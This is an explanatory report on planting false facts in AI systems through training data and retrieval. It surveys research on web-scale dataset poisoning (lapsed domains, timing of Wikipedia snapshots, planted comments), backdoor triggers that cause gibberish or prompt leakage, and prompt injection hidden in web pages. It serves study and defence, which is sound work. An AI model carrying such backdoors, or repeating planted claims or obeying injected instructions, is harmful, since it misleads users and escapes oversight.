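# Planted False Facts in AI Systems: How They Get In, How They Are Traced and How Sources Can Be Checked

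## What is an artificial historical fact, and where can one enter an AI system?

An artificial historical fact is a false claim that search engines and AI systems present as fact because their sources repeat it. The term is not yet standard. It comes from Michael Ferguson, a US Army captain studying for a doctorate in history, who used it in *Entering the age of artificial truth*, a 2023 opinion article in the Washington news outlet The Hill.

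Ferguson's example was a quotation falsely attributed to Thucydides, the Athenian general and historian of the fifth century BC, which says that a society that separates its scholars from its warriors "will have its thinking done by cowards ...". Google and Bing returned many pages crediting the line to Thucydides, and ChatGPT included it in its top three answers to the prompt "Thucydides quotes". The line derives from William Butler, a Victorian army officer. In his *Life of Charles George Gordon* (1889), Butler complained that the English treat the soldier as a separate species of man, and warned that a nation that insists on dividing the fighting man from the thinking man is "liable to find its fighting done by fools and its thinking ...". (Ferguson dates the book to 1891, the year of a reprint.) A page later Butler quotes the critic John Ruskin on "the brave men fighting, and the cowards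 thinking", so the idea was probably not Butler's own.

In *The Society That Separates Its Scholars From Its Keyboard Warriors…*, Neville Morley, a classicist at the University of Exeter, tracked the misquotation on Twitter by sampling four weeks of posts from each year between 2010 and 2021. It was the third most common Thucydides quotation there, genuine or fake, though it took off only in 2013. Quotation websites helped spread it. Most of them ignored requests to relabel the line, and Goodreads, which many users treat as an authority, mostly refused to change quotations that enough people had liked. Morley also ran an account that corrected the error wherever it appeared. Some of the people it corrected defended the attribution by pointing to the "many attributions to Thucydides online". Others reasoned that Butler must have copied Thucydides, who lived earlier.

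Readers took each copy as further evidence. Ferguson thought the same thing happens with software, and that the breadth of online data can lead programs to treat a claim as true because it appears often. One prompt to one chatbot in 2023 can't establish that, and a quotation is a low-stakes case. Ferguson worried about the higher-stakes cases that could follow, such as an official checking the history behind a foreign policy decision or an analyst working from selectively declassified intelligence.

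Ferguson mainly had unplanned errors in mind, but the definition fits just as well when somebody deliberately puts a false claim into a source so that an AI system will repeat it. This is called a planted claim. One example is bixonimania, a disease that experimenters invented and wrote up to see whether AI assistants would pass it on. The similar phrase "artificial history" has a different meaning. *The Rise of Artificial History* (Forman and Neikrie, 2024) uses it for fictional footage and records that people make with generative AI, such as newsreels from a world in which Nazi Germany won the war. The AI produces the fiction in those cases, whereas in Ferguson's it repeats one that people had already written.

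### Circular citation before AI

False claims acquired good references long before chatbots existed, and the best-documented route was through Wikipedia. *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark* (Walsh, 2014) recounts a case that Eric Randall had reported in The New Yorker.

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal is also known as a Brazilian aardvark. Breves had made the name up and cited no source. About a year later the edit was still in place, and a web search for the phrase brought up hundreds of other sites about coatis. In June 2010 several British newspapers ran a story about exotic animals living wild in Britain. The Independent, the Daily Express and Metro all used the name, and The Daily Telegraph put it in a headline. Wikipedia asks for published sources, so the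 coati article then cited the Telegraph for the name, although the newspaper had presumably taken it from Wikipedia or from a site that had. University presses also printed the name.

The cartoonist Randall Munroe called this process "citogenesis" in 2011. Intelligence analysts have an older term, circular reporting, for information that seems to come from several independent sources but comes from one.

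The name "Brazilian aardvark" could be traced to Breves's edit because a Google search found no use of the phrase before that month. After The New Yorker's story appeared in May 2014, an editor on the coati article's Wikipedia discussion page asked others not to restore the name without a source from before 2008. Somebody objected that coatis *are* now known as Brazilian aardvarks, at least on the internet, and that the article should include the name with a note on its origin. The objection has some merit, since enough use can make a nickname real, but repetition can't make an invented quotation or disease real, and those are closer to the claims that matter in this report.

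Breves was joking, but Shane Fitzgerald, a student at University College Dublin, was running an experiment to show that journalists use Wikipedia as a primary source. *The Wikiback Effect*, in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how he added invented quotations to the film composer Maurice Jarre's Wikipedia page immediately after Jarre died in 2009. The Guardian opened its obituary with one of them ("My life has been one long soundtrack") and later had to print a correction. If a language model, rather than an obituary writer, had picked up the quotation, it would have been a planted claim in the full sense.

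### The first way in: training data

A language model takes in text from the web in two ways, and a false claim can enter through either. The slower one is training, which starts with a crawl. A program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The best-known public collection is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that is free to download. Common Crawl says it gathers several billion new pages every month. The New York Times said in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI that Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, the model family that preceded ChatGPT, Press Gazette reports. Leading companies disclose little about their current mixes, but in *Olmo 3* (2025), one of the most fully documented open projects, most of the pretraining text also came from Common Crawl.

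Raw web crawls are mostly junk, so developers filter them. For *Olmo 3*, simple rules removed 76% of the pool, and a test for English removed another 2.5%. The rules target things like lines with too many digits or shop boilerplate such as "items in cart". The developers of its predecessor, OLMo 2, filtered more strictly. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), they started with web pages that had already been deduplicated and filtered by similar rules, then kept only the top 10% as scored by a small quality classifier. They then added academic papers, mathematics, code and Wikipedia.

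These steps select for clean, well-formed prose and don't check whether it is true, so a neatly written hoax may well do better than a true but badly formatted forum post.

In pretraining, the next stage, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make the actual next token a little more likely. The smaller OLMo 2 models trained this way on 4 trillion tokens. The procedure rewards matching what people wrote. If most pages that quote the line about cowards and fools go on to name Thucydides, then "Thucydides" is the correct prediction, and a model that answered "Butler" would score worse. Ferguson's remark about volume and veracity has a fairly literal basis here, although the number of repetitions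 needed has to be found by experiment.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward the responses that people or automatic graders prefer. These stages use far less text than pretraining and mostly shape how the model answers. Developers can use them to correct a particular falsehood that somebody has noticed, but nobody searches the trillions of tokens of pretraining text for the others.

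### The second way in: retrieval

Many assistants also look up information when a user asks a question, a process called retrieval. The assistant turns the question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns the top-ranked matching pages. The software copies text from some of them into the model's prompt, next to the user's question, and the model writes an answer from this material, with citations. A false claim can enter this way without being in the model's weights. Its page only has to match the query, rank high enough for the assistant to open it, and contain a passage that seems to answer the question.

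A false fact can enter an AI system without anyone planting it. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as though it were factual. The writer presumably expected readers to notice the date and recognize the joke. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens with this case.

A false claim can reach an AI system's answers much faster through retrieval than through training. Retrieval only requires a search engine to have indexed the page, which can take days or less. Training can take many months, because a crawler must visit the page and developers must assemble a data set, then train, test and release a model.

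A claim that enters the weights slowly, through training, lasts as long as the model remains in use. It can surface when no search takes place and the user has no link to click, and it may pass to the next model if developers train that one on the same archives. A retrieved claim is easier to displace, because a better page can push it out of the search results at any time. The exception is a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, because there may be no better page.

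Taking the page down mostly works when an assistant retrieves its information through a search engine. Once the search engine refreshes its index, the assistant stops finding the page, though it may still find copies on other sites. Removing the page has no effect on a model already trained on it, because the model's weights don't change.

Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, explained in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that the organisation cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for a removal, Common Crawl filters the address out of later crawls and hides it from its public search tools. Skrenta was replying to an investigation by The Atlantic. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, the magazine's reporter found many articles still in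 the archive whose publishers had asked for their removal, and no sign that anyone had modified a content file since 2016. Skrenta denies having misled publishers, but the two accounts agree that archive files are left unedited after publication.

That dispute is about copyright, but the same files also contain the hoaxes. A developer who builds a training set in 2027 from a 2024 crawl gets the page as it was in 2024, even if its owner has since changed or deleted it. A later correction is added as another document alongside the original. Developers can remove an address from their own copy of the data if someone has told them which one to remove.

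### Hallucination, prompt injection and backdoors

Three other failures produce wrong or unwanted answers and are often confused with planted claims. The most common is hallucination, in which the model invents the falsehood itself. A language model generates likely text, which can include plausible court cases or journal references that don't exist. Shao uses the word more broadly, for any plausible but inaccurate output, and so counts the computing bees as a hallucination. This broader definition combines two kinds of error that need to be traced differently. A person could find the source of the bees claim and recognise it as a joke, but searching for the source of an invented court case is futile because there is none. Web search reduces hallucination without eliminating it, as Shao notes, but it may also let planted claims in.

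In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling any AI system that reads it to recommend a certain product or forward private data. A planted claim is an ordinary false sentence that contains no instructions. Even a model that ignored every command in the documents it retrieved would therefore still repeat their false statements, because its job is to repeat what the documents state.

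A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody plants through training data and that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, which makes the backdoor hard to discover but also limits whom it affects. A planted fact is useful to its author only if it comes up for anyone who asks about the topic. It also has to compete with any true text on that topic in the training data, a problem that a nonsense trigger doesn't have. The number of documents needed to install a backdoor in an experiment therefore doesn't carry over directly to false facts.

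Hallucinations and artificial historical facts overlap in practice because people publish what models write. Once an invented reference is on a web page, it has a source like any other, and the next crawler will collect it. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that more than 5% of newly created Wikipedia articles contained passages probably written by AI, and points out that any such article that editors accept will end up in training data. This repeats the aardvark's circle, with a model in place of the newspaper. *When Generated Information Returns*, an experiment from October 2026, fed generated text back to models as source material and found that complete false claims appeared more often in the output. The output endorsed those claims less openly, and some were worded cautiously or attributed to others.

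## How does a false claim on the web get into training data?

A model can learn a false claim from the web only if someone puts it on a page that a crawler saves and the claim survives conversion to plain text and the developer's filters. For a long time, most researchers studying data poisoning (adding material to training data to change what a model does) assumed an attacker who could already alter the data, and asked how much damage would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could alter the data in the first place, and found two cheap ways to do it.

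### Pages that change at the wrong moment

The first weakness affects datasets published as lists of web addresses. A collection of captioned images can run to hundreds of terabytes, and other people own the pictures, so its makers often publish only the captions and the addresses of the images. Everyone who uses the dataset then has to download the images, perhaps years later. By that time some of the domain names have lapsed, and whoever buys one decides what the old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets and calculated that, at 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each. Older datasets had more images on lapsed domains, but new ones could have them too. Collecting the addresses for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were on lapsed domains that anyone could have bought for under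 $1,000 in total.

To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought a few of the lapsed domains, returned an error message to every request for an image and logged the visitors. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that anyone had already tried to poison the datasets this way, and found only a domain speculator whose site answered every image request with an advertisement.

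The second weakness concerns Wikipedia, which bars crawlers from its live site and instead publishes periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but a copy made before they do keeps the bad edit permanently. The copying follows a published schedule and a predictable order, so an outsider can estimate when it will reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit histories that an attacker could get false text into the saved version of 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They didn't edit any articles to test this, and they expected Wikipedia's blocks and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below these numbers. The false name "Brazilian aardvark" didn't depend on this kind of timing, because it stayed in the coati article for at least a year.

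Both problems have partial remedies. After the researchers contacted the datasets' maintainers, six of the ten datasets added hashes, digital fingerprints that let a downloader reject any file that has changed. But this loses a lot of data. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Checking hashes would reject the other 1.8 million, even if the changes were harmless. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that later corrections could be included.

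Reviewers objected that the first attack works only on datasets without ordinary protections. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked them. Neither remedy protects Common Crawl much, because no trusted earlier version of the web exists to compare pages with, and nobody checks the whole web for bad edits.

Wikipedia also makes up a smaller share of training data than it used to. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train *Olmo 3*. Nearly all the rest of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl.

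### Text posted in comment sections

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked for a way into that much larger remainder. Their imagined attacker owns no websites, has no access to the developer's systems and doesn't know which pages will end up in the collection. All this person can do is post comments under other people's articles in bulk and hope that some get through. To estimate how many would, Graf and colleagues split the journey into three stages and multiplied the probabilities, a method they call HALFLIFE:

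P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The second and third probabilities apply only to text that got through the stage before.

For the first term, they searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl by Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them.

For the second, they took saved copies of such pages and replaced the real comments with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They ran the copies through the extraction program used for Dolma 3, which tries to keep a page's main text and discard menus and other surrounding material. The planted comments remained in the extracted text 71.9% of the time.

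The third term is the share of pages that pass Dolma 3's filters. The simple rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the English test passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest, so about 5.5% passed all three. A further step that removes duplicate documents made no difference, probably because two different articles with the same comment don't count as duplicates.

The full calculation is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13% of pages. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) Souly and colleagues had found in 2025 that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor, so Graf and colleagues asked how many pages an attacker would have to try to get that many into the collection. Dividing 250 by 0.0013 gives roughly 190,000.

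That figure counts every page tried, including the 96.6% without comments, so far fewer comments would be posted, around 6,300. But only about 23% of the pages with comments had a form that accepted posts without an account. Spam filters and moderators would also remove some comments, and a saved copy of a page doesn't show whether it has either. The estimate doesn't account for the chance that the crawler returns while the comment is still up, because the sample consists of pages Common Crawl had already collected.

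Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. The comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because an attacker would have to comment on every eligible page in a crawl of billions to reach 0.13%. Each successful comment would also add only a few dozen words to the bottom of someone else's article, while each Wikipedia document is an entire entry.

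Of the three terms, extraction is the easiest for a developer to change. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a dataset of German academic web pages, used a different extraction program with comments switched off. In a dataset built this way, the second term is roughly zero, so almost no planted comments get in. This also removes genuine discussion, which some developers may want to keep. Graf and colleagues also suggest treating pages with open comment forms with more suspicion, and comparing successive crawls of a page to spot newly added comments.

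### Why advertisements fail

The same method gave the opposite result for advertisements, which also let outsiders put words on pages they don't own. Anybody with a budget can buy space on thousands of sites at once. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and did not find a single text advertisement. Almost 93% of the slots were empty containers. Advertising networks fill a slot only when a visitor's browser runs the page's JavaScript, and Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it, without running any code.

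Some crawlers load pages in a full browser, so Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 pages that way. Most slots were now filled, but three quarters of them held a frame whose contents can't be read from the surrounding page. The little text that appeared was Google's own topic suggestions and stray code.

The same obstacle exists outside advertising. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a research group at the Atlantic Council, found that Common Crawl had stored several pages from a network of pro-China sites without the article text, because those sites also used JavaScript to load it.

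### What filters and rewriting remove

Graf and colleagues found little evidence that filters recognise planted text. Pages with planted comments survived filtering 5.5% of the time, against 7.2% for pages with ordinary comments, a gap the researchers didn't consider significant. Survival also didn't improve significantly when they had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had passed. That makes sense if the filters' decisions depend mostly on the rest of the page. One comment in this test, which claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, passed the quality filter comfortably.

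The respectable article around a comment helps it get into training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied standalone false documents instead. Their main example was Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI companies use to feed crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate errors. In a hand-checked sample, 41.8% of its text documents stated a fabricated fact, such as a baseball game involving the nonexistent Fort Worth Astros.

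The researchers ran Poison Fountain's text through rebuilt versions of the filters behind three open training collections. C4's filters let 50.8% of it through, FineWeb's 13.0% and DCLM's 0.1%. Strict filtering can evidently keep nearly all of it out, but the filters don't detect the errors. Most of the removals came from a single rule requiring most words to contain a letter. Much of the text resembles technical manuals, which are full of numbers and symbols, and the rule rejected genuine manuals at an even higher rate. FineWeb's filters passed 0.3% of those. DCLM's quality classifier, applied on its own, put 42.6% of the fakes above its threshold for keeping, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

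Zhang and colleagues also report a case from the live web, which Graf and colleagues couldn't. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that serve generated text to crawlers. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. Most came from Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Nepenthes had been online since early 2025, long enough for its pages to have reached FineWeb. Two crawls had captured 36 of the maze's pages, and when the researchers searched the FineWeb documents drawn from those crawls, they found one of them, which contained a sentence about "the Red Sox against the Dutch". Their rebuilt filters passed 3.0% of archived maze pages, and at that rate about one of the 36 would be expected to get through. This suggests that estimates of this kind are roughly right, though a single page is weak evidence and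 it contained gibberish rather than a false claim.

After filtering, some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this step by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, a backdoor's trigger string in 6.7%, and claims that one brand was better than another in 65.3%. Paraphrasing is meant to change a text's wording but keep its meaning, so most planted assertions survive it, while attacks that depend on an exact string usually fail. Rewriting is therefore a weak defence against planted facts, and it may even help them by removing clumsy phrasing that would have made a reader suspicious.

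All the comment figures come from simulation. Graf and colleagues posted real comments only to a private copy of WordPress, the most common comment platform in their sample, because experimenting on other people's sites could have caused harm. Their survival rates also come from one set of open filters, and other pipelines differ a good deal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that started with 245 billion raw pages from commercial crawls and part of Common Crawl, sorted them by subject, and filtered each group separately. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what their filters do, so the true rate for a commercial model could be well above or well below 0.13%.

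### Whether the surviving text changes a model

Graf and colleagues then trained models on planted comments. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 short questions and answers for each pair, all favouring the first name. They put 40 from each set into the training data and kept 20 for testing. For each test question, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring, say, Citroën than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted text gave the answer favouring the first name a higher probability 51% to 57% of the time.

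They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the individual weights), with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They tested each model before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations. These conversations contained no planted text. The table shows the rise in preference for the planted brand, in percentage points over an unpoisoned model of the same size.

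| Parameters | Before tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the planted text clearly worked. At the lowest rate, it worked better on the larger models, though their size may not be the reason. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, so at the same percentage, the largest model's training data contained about 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest's.

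Tuning then removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shift in those two was between one and three points, which is hard to distinguish from noise with so few test questions. The table's figures come from comments laid out like a chatbot transcript, which a filter could easily catch. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, so that the text looked more like something a person would post, the largest model showed no effect after tuning.

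This result is more reassuring than earlier work. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that three of four kinds of attack measurably persisted through post-training when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. Graf and colleagues took their brand test from that paper. The newer result covers only one kind of attack, and its largest model is tiny by current standards, so the trend may not hold for larger models.

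A brand preference is also an odd substitute for a false fact. Whether Citroën is better than Renault has no settled answer, so there was little to contradict the planted comments, whereas there would be much more to contradict a false date for a famous battle.

The study's page estimate is also hard to compare with its training experiments. The estimate of 190,000 pages is for getting 250 documents into a collection, but the experiments measured planted text as a percentage of the training data. *Olmo 3* trained on a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. Even the lowest rate tested, 0.001%, would be 59 million tokens of that, or more than a million surviving comments. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try close to 900 million pages. If the number of copies matters more than their share of the data, as the 250-document result suggests for backdoors, the attacker would need to try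 far fewer.

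## How much false text does it take to change what a model says?

An attacker might need to supply a fixed share of a model's training data, or a fixed number of documents regardless of the data set's size. Most research before late 2025 assumed a share. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training tokens. For *Olmo 3*, that would be 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents of 1,700 tokens each. A government could perhaps produce and spread that much text, but a lone hoaxer couldn't, and the job would get harder as training sets grew. If a few hundred documents are enough for a training set of any size, though, almost anyone with a few websites could try. Larger models might then be easier targets, because larger crawls take in more pages that outsiders can edit.

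### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, using the largest pretraining-poisoning experiments up to that time. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio earlier research had found most efficient. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the data sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each data set.

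Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared in its prompt, and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

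The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the largest run:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. In the standard run for the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the data and had a similar effect.

The pattern also held for a different behaviour and a later stage of training. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and whether the trigger worked again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also planted a trigger in a finished chatbot by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small, specialised data set). Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

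These experiments planted behaviours rather than false facts. The 250 documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger, so the number doesn't show how many documents it takes to plant a false claim. Clean text does little to counteract a trigger that never appears in it. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more documents, and they didn't test whether the planted behaviour survives realistic post-training, though further training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German.

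When a planted behaviour depends on a trigger, adding clean data can even strengthen it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and gets an obsolete name from a book of 1838. When Michael then asked about other subjects, about 8% of the model's answers read as if they came from the 19th century. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which users called James or Alice made the same request and got a name still in use, and the figure rose to 72%. They suggest that the contrast lets training tie the old-fashioned style to the name Michael rather than to questions about birds. A planted fact has no trigger, so clean data can't strengthen it in this way.

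### Claims planted during pretraining

Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In one of their four attacks, which they called belief manipulation, they used 0.1% of the data to plant claims about 100 pairs of things. Half the pairs were rival products, and half were factual comparisons in which the planted answer was always wrong, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest or that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. For each pair, they put 40 questions with slanted answers into the training data and kept another ten for testing. They scored the tests by comparing the probabilities of the two answers, as Graf and colleagues later did.

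The models then went through two stages of post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They still favoured the planted answers more than unpoisoned models did, for both facts and products. Two triggered behaviours, producing gibberish and repeating the model's private prompt, also survived. A trigger meant to switch off the model's safety training did not measurably survive.

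This is good evidence that a false fact can outlast post-training, but the experiment used a lot of false text. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, so if the researchers divided it evenly, each false claim got about a million, more than twice what Souly and colleagues used for their whole attack. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller shares only for the gibberish attack, which still worked at 0.001%. They also trained their models on only about 5% of the text used in a full training run, so the models may have learned the true answers less well.

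In a *Nature Medicine* study led from New York University, Alber and colleagues (2025) planted medical falsehoods in much smaller shares of the training data. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which a language model wrote for about $5. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content, a modest increase. At the same share and price, enough articles for a training run the size of *Olmo 3*'s would cost about $300, so even an attacker who needs a fixed share can easily afford the writing. Getting some 118,000 articles onto pages that a crawler saves and a filter keeps would be much harder.

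The most widely used open medical benchmarks did not reveal which models Alber and colleagues had poisoned, according to NYU Langone, New York University's medical centre. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* similarly reports that GPT-4o scored about the same on standard medical tests after fine-tuning on false medical data. A benchmark's questions are spread across a whole field, so few or none may test the planted claim.

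Planted false facts may have little effect on a model's score on general questions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) planted false capital cities in a model with 9 billion parameters and then gave it 14,042 general questions. It scored 4.4 percentage points below the original model. A copy trained in the same way on true capitals lost almost as much, and the 0.3-point difference between the two copies was small enough to be chance.

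Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers, instead of its test scores, against a knowledge graph, which is a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease. A program picks out the medical claims in an answer, looks for each one in the graph, and flags those it can't match. In a simulation, according to NYU Langone, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, almost in real time. The method doesn't require anyone to know which training documents were false. However, the 91.9% figure doesn't account for false alarms, and a true finding too recent to be in the graph would presumably cause one. Medicine also has unusually good databases to check against, and nobody maintains a comparable one for subjects such as the careers of minor Victorian officers.

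### Competing with true text

A simple calculation shows why a claim that contradicts many documents should be harder to plant than one about which nothing else exists. Suppose that *n* training documents give a false year for a battle and *m* give the true one, in otherwise similar sentences. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the false year, training pushes *p* towards the value that minimises

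−*n* log *p* − *m* log(1 − *p*)

and the minimum is at *p* = *n* / (*n* + *m*). With 250 false documents and 250,000 true ones, *p* is about 0.1%. With 250 false documents and no true ones, it is 1. On this account, what matters is the false claim's share of the text on that one question, not its share of the whole training set. Someone lying about a famous battle would have to match thousands of pages, while the inventor of a new disease would have no competition.

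In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) took finished models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France and the fastest land animal. They varied the share of these statements that were false and counted how often the models then gave the false answer.

| False share of the statements | Answers giving the false version |
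|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55% |

A quarter to a third of the answers typically matched neither version, so these rates follow the formula fairly closely. False statements had little effect when true ones outnumbered them.

In their results, common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which is surprising because the common facts must have appeared far more often in the models' original training. One possible reason is that the new training text contained only these statements, with none of the many true pages from pretraining to counteract them.

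The formula also leaves out the effect of unrelated text. *Hubble* (2025) describes models built to study memorisation, trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens with the same passages inserted. Models trained on the larger set remembered the passages less well, an effect called dilution. The passages included private details and test questions, which the rest of the data was unlikely to contradict. So the size of the whole training set seems to matter for remembering content, unlike for responding to a trigger. An uncontested false claim may therefore need more copies as training sets grow, though far fewer than a contested one. This fits with *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), which found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it.

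Some documents also influence a model more than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained models on conflicting information and found that the models learned faster from formal, correctly spelled text and favoured its version of the facts. The effect was stronger in larger models. It arose because such text resembled the majority of the training data, and the researchers could create or remove preferences by changing what the majority looked like. A hoax written like an encyclopedia entry may therefore have more influence than the same hoax in a careless forum post.

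False text may also have more effect when it is consistent. In the experiments in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), each problem appeared twice in the training data, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct answer half of the probability. When the wrong answers followed a pattern the model could learn, the correct answer's share, measured against all possible wrong answers together, fell from about 55% to about 43%. Even then, the model gave the correct answer more probability than the specific wrong answer in the data. This suggests that many people making different mistakes do less damage than a campaign repeating one coherent story, although the result may not apply to false dates or names, which usually follow no rule a model could learn.

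A direct comparison would use the same number of documents to plant a contested claim and an uncontested one. Zhang and colleagues came close by using the same number of questions for false facts and product preferences. They succeeded in planting both, but with a million tokens per claim, any difference in difficulty might not show. Repeating the test with far fewer tokens per claim would be more informative.

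### False text added to a finished model

Developers often train an existing model further to update or specialise it, and at this stage a small amount of text can change an answer. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight already trained models on text that included 1,000 false statements for each country they targeted, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The largest model had 48 billion parameters and used about 3 billion at a time. On direct questions, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. After 500 statements per country, two of the smallest models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so the threshold for these two was around several hundred short sentences.

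The pretraining text had given "Paris" as the answer many times, but this didn't protect the models. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, true statements did protect the models when they made up 90% of the new text. It seems to matter a good deal whether the true text is present at the same stage of training as the false text.

The amount of text it takes to get a false answer doesn't show how firmly a model holds the planted fact, because changing the direct answer didn't always change answers that depended on it. Tian and Rizoiu also had the models play a guessing game with eight city cards. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among a group of four cities, and a fixed program chose a card from its answers. Models trained on false capitals led the program to the false card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on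 true ones. The increase showed no clear trend with model size. It was 1.7 points for a model with 8 billion parameters, 10.3 for one with 9 billion and 3.8 for the largest.

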